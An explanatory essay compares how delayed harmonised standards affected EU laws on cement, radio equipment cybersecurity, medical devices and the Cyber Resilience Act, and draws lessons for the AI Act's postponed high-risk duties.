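The Construction Products Directive appeared in the Official Journal in February 1989, according to the European Commission's *Construction products (CPD/CPR)*. Its essential requirements, such as stability and fire safety, applied to finished buildings. A laboratory can't test cement directly for a building's stability, so the directive left it to harmonised standards to specify which properties of cement matter to a building and how to measure them. Makers of unusual products could apply for an individual technical approval, but cement makers had to wait for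 a standard because the Commission had requested one.

That standard, EN 197-1, was adopted in 2000 and was the first harmonised standard for any construction product, according to CEN (2008). CEN had published a trial version eight years earlier, in 1992. Genorma's *EN 197-1:2000* (2000) lists the standard's 27 kinds of cement, six strength classes, and mechanical, physical and chemical requirements. To check the strength class, a laboratory mixes the cement with sand and water, casts small bars, and crushes them after 28 days. Cement in class 42.5 must withstand at least 42.5 newtons per square millimetre. CE marking for cement began in 2001.

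National building rules still covered cement during those years, so the delay mainly affected trade. A company selling cement in five countries could face five sets of tests. In its request for the cement standards, the European Commission described removing technical barriers to trade as one of the directive's aims.

A regulation replaced the directive in 2011 but kept the link to standards. A manufacturer has to declare a product's performance and affix the CE mark if a harmonised standard covers the product, but generally not otherwise. This makes the law slow to adapt. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, reports that the revision of the cement standard EN 197-1 has taken more than a decade. The European cement association Cembureau says the revision is still under way after a new request from the Commission. Until it is finished, a company whose new cement recipe is not on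 the standard's list has to find another route to the CE mark.

### Radio equipment and the optional password

The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 includes cybersecurity duties, but they apply only once the Commission lists the products they cover. In October 2021 the Commission listed internet-connected devices, toys, childcare products and wearables, among others, and set a start date of 1 August 2024. It did not request the standards until 2022. When CEN and CENELEC needed more time, the Commission moved the start date to 1 August 2025.

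A maker that applies cited standards in full may assess its own product against these duties, while any other maker must have a notified body assess it. Smith writes that the lack of standards forced nearly all manufacturers to plan for expensive outside assessment. If the duties had started in 2024, makers of baby monitors, fitness trackers and connected toys would all have needed notified bodies at the same time.

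Authorities could act against the worst products in the meantime. In 2017 Germany's Bundesnetzagentur banned a doll called My Friend Cayla, whose microphone strangers could reach over an unprotected Bluetooth connection. The agency used a German law against disguised surveillance devices, which required it to show what the doll could do but not to decide how secure a toy should be.

CEN and CENELEC finished the three standards, known as EN 18031, in 2024. The European Commission cited them six months before the duties began, but with restrictions, set out in its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025). The standards allow devices whose users can choose not to set a password. The Commission considered this unsafe, so such devices get no presumption of conformity. Toys and childcare devices get the presumption only if they have parental control. For devices that handle money,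 the standards list several ways to secure software updates, but the Commission found that none was sufficient alone.

Products that do not meet these conditions need a certificate from a notified body, according to *The European Commission has incorporated EN 18031 into the harmonized standard*, a notice from the Chinese research institute CAICT. An inspector can therefore unpack a baby monitor, try to set it up without a password, and ask for the certificate if that works. If the maker has none, the inspector has good evidence of a breach without measuring how secure the monitor is.

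The Commission could restrict the AI Act's risk management standard in the same way, but an overly lenient limit on wrongly rejected job applicants is harder to recognize than an optional password.

The Cyber Resilience Act will replace the radio rules on 11 December 2027, according to CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30*. By then, manufacturers will have worked under the radio rules for a little over two years.

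### Medical devices and the queue for assessors

The EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017 to replace older directives. It began to apply on 26 May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. No standard had yet been cited under it. Seven weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) cited the first five. The Commission added nine more in January 2022, according to Schmidt Export, a certification consultancy. The deadlines for the rest have moved repeatedly, according to AgencyIQ's *New MDR/IVDR standardization request adds standards, moves deadlines*. Casus Consulting counts 65 citations out of 277 requested standards.

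The regulation worked without most of its citations because the methods already existed. One of the first five standards, for example, describes tests for whether a device irritates the skin. A laboratory could run those tests before July 2021 and get the same result as afterwards, and the maker lacked only the presumption of conformity. Casus Consulting says that notified bodies generally expect makers to apply the relevant harmonised standards or give strong evidence that another solution is equally safe.

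The bigger problem was a shortage of notified bodies. The regulation required these bodies to qualify again under stricter rules, and only about 20 had done so when it began to apply. By October 2022, notified bodies had received more than 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates. Thousands of certificates under the old directives were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices they relied on. In March 2023, legislators gave makers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk, if they applied to a notified body by May 2024.

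Citing all 277 standards in 2021 might have shortened each assessment, because an assessor can check a test faster against a cited standard than against a maker's own argument. It would not have created more notified bodies, and some makers also applied late. These causes of delay are hard to separate, but the legislators' remedy addressed the backlog of assessments.

Some duties started on time in May 2021, even for older devices. Their makers had to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents under the new rules, although the old certificates remained valid. An authority could therefore penalise a maker for hiding a fault in a heart valve years before anyone reassessed the valve's design.

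### The Cyber Resilience Act starts with reporting

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for most hardware and software sold in the EU. When legislators adopted it in October 2024, they set an earlier date for its reporting duties than for its design requirements. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, their products will also have to be secure by design, for example by having safe default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stanislavova, 2026, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

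*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the deadlines. If a smart-lock maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that burglars are using a flaw in its app, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

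An authority can prove that a maker reported late by comparing the time stamp on its report with the date of the email in which it learned of the flaw. Deciding whether an incident was "severe" takes more judgment, though the act lists criteria.

Stanislavova notes that the reporting duty also covers products sold before September 2026. Legislators could include them because a company can report a flaw in an old lock without redesigning it. Making locks already on people's doors meet a design requirement would have been far more expensive.

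### How reporting has gone so far

The main practical problem was the single online platform, run by ENISA, that manufacturers must use to send reports. It was not yet live in late June, less than three months before the reporting duty began on 11 September, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026). ENISA published the list of national cybersecurity teams that receive the reports on 4 September, one week before the duty began (cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States*, 2026). Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported on 14 September that the platform was live.

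ENISA upgraded the platform on 20 October and changed how companies register additional staff, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or how many were late. A count would be hard to interpret at first, because few reports could mean either that attackers found few flaws or that companies did not report them.

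A reporting duty can't work without a place to send reports and staff to read them. The EU's medical device database was years late, so manufacturers had to keep sending incident reports to national authorities. An AI incident law could have the same problem if it took effect before an office was ready to receive reports.

### Where the cybersecurity standards stand

The European Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2025. The first came out on 18 November 2026 and covers general principles for managing cybersecurity, from a product's design to the end of its life. More than 30 others are in preparation, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

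IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that there are no plans to cite this first standard in the Official Journal, so companies that follow it should not expect a presumption of conformity. Among the general standards, only the one on handling vulnerabilities is currently expected to be cited. Standards for particular products are also meant to give a presumption. In August the telecommunications standards body ETSI put 17 drafts up for approval (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*), covering products such as browsers and password managers.

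The deadlines have begun to slip here too. In November the Commission gave the standards bodies three more months for all the product standards, until the end of January 2027. The general standard on technical measures, such as authentication and secure updates, is due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the design duties begin. If the Commission took three months to assess and cite it, as it did with the AI Act's quality management standard, the citation would come about seven weeks after the duties began.

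A late citation would affect some makers much more than others. Most can assess their own products with or without a standard. Makers of certain "important" products, such as password managers, can do so only if they apply harmonised standards, common specifications or a European certification scheme. Otherwise they need a notified body, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) explains. Firewalls and smart cards need an outside check even if their makers apply a standard. The Commission wants enough notified bodies in place by 11 December 2026, a year before the design duties start. This should reduce the risk of a queue like the one for medical devices.

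According to the same guide, the delay to the standards did not move the reporting date. Under the AI Act, by contrast, legislators postponed incident reporting for high-risk systems along with the accuracy requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act shows that the EU can separate reporting duties from those that depend on standards when it plans to do so from the start.

### What actually held these laws up

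Late standards caused different problems because each law used standards differently. CE marking for cement was impossible without a standard, so it had to wait for one. Without a standard, radio equipment makers would have had to use notified bodies. Medical device makers needed a notified body for most products anyway, and the shortage of these bodies caused more problems than the missing citations of standards. The start of vulnerability reporting did not depend on standards.

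Under the AI Act, hiring software is treated like an ordinary product under the Cyber Resilience Act, because its provider assesses it with or without a standard. Facial recognition is more like radio equipment, because a provider with no standard to follow needs a notified body. AI in medical devices will depend on notified bodies that are still assessing older devices. The last deadlines for those older devices, under the 2023 extension, are at the end of 2027 and 2028, and the AI Act's duties for products start between them, in August 2028. More assessors might help makers of medical AI more than another standard would. No AI Act duty has to wait for a committee to finish its work, as everything under the cement directive did.

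Even a finished standard can fail to be cited by the Commission. SIQ, a Slovenian testing company, reports that in October 2025 three consultants who assess standards for compliance with EU law made about 500 comments on a new edition of a widely used safety standard for electronics. Several comments called for substantial changes. The standard's committee stopped working with the consultants on that edition, and SIQ considers it highly unlikely that the Commission will cite it. Electronics makers can use an older cited edition for now, but makers of AI systems would have no older edition to use if the Commission rejected the standard on bias.

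### Where the comparison with AI is weak

A 28-day cement test is useful because the maker will probably still be selling the same recipe when the result arrives, and for years afterwards. AI developers can release a new version of a model every month, so a test of January's version may be a poor guide to the one on sale in March. A committee that spends eight years improving a draft, as the cement committee did, could end up with a test for systems nobody uses any more.

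This objection applies more to particular tests than to methods. A rule for drawing a fair sample of job applications works for every version of a hiring tool. Credit-scoring systems tend to change less often than chatbots, partly because banks have to justify changes to their supervisors. A standard could also require a new test after each significant change.

Software security is closer to AI than cement is, because products and attacks both change quickly. The Cyber Resilience Act requires "state of the art" protection for data without naming an encryption method. Stanislavova reports that the US National Security Agency and eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, recently urged organisations to move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The agency had warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies could threaten existing systems. A law that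 named today's encryption methods might soon require the wrong ones. Open wording avoids this, but an inspector has to prove what the state of the art was when the product went on sale. IBF Solutions expects security standards to remain less concrete than those for machinery.

AI also lacks some of the test methods that the other industries had. Medical device makers could use established tests while they waited for standards to be cited, and cement makers had measured strength for generations. Smith notes that the Commission asked for AI standards in areas with no state of the art. The medical device example therefore supports starting a duty before its standards are cited, but offers little evidence on whether to start one before anyone knows how to measure compliance.

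Older laws filled the gap in some of these cases. National rules covered cement, and medical devices already on sale had certificates under the earlier directives. No older EU rule covers the accuracy of hiring software, so the AI Act's postponement leaves job applicants with less protection than the owners of a new building had in 1995.

If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that act's security requirements, it also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A provider could therefore use the new security standards for that part of the work, but would still have to consider attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the training data. The Cyber Resilience Act's design duties start nine days after the AI Act's first high-risk duties.
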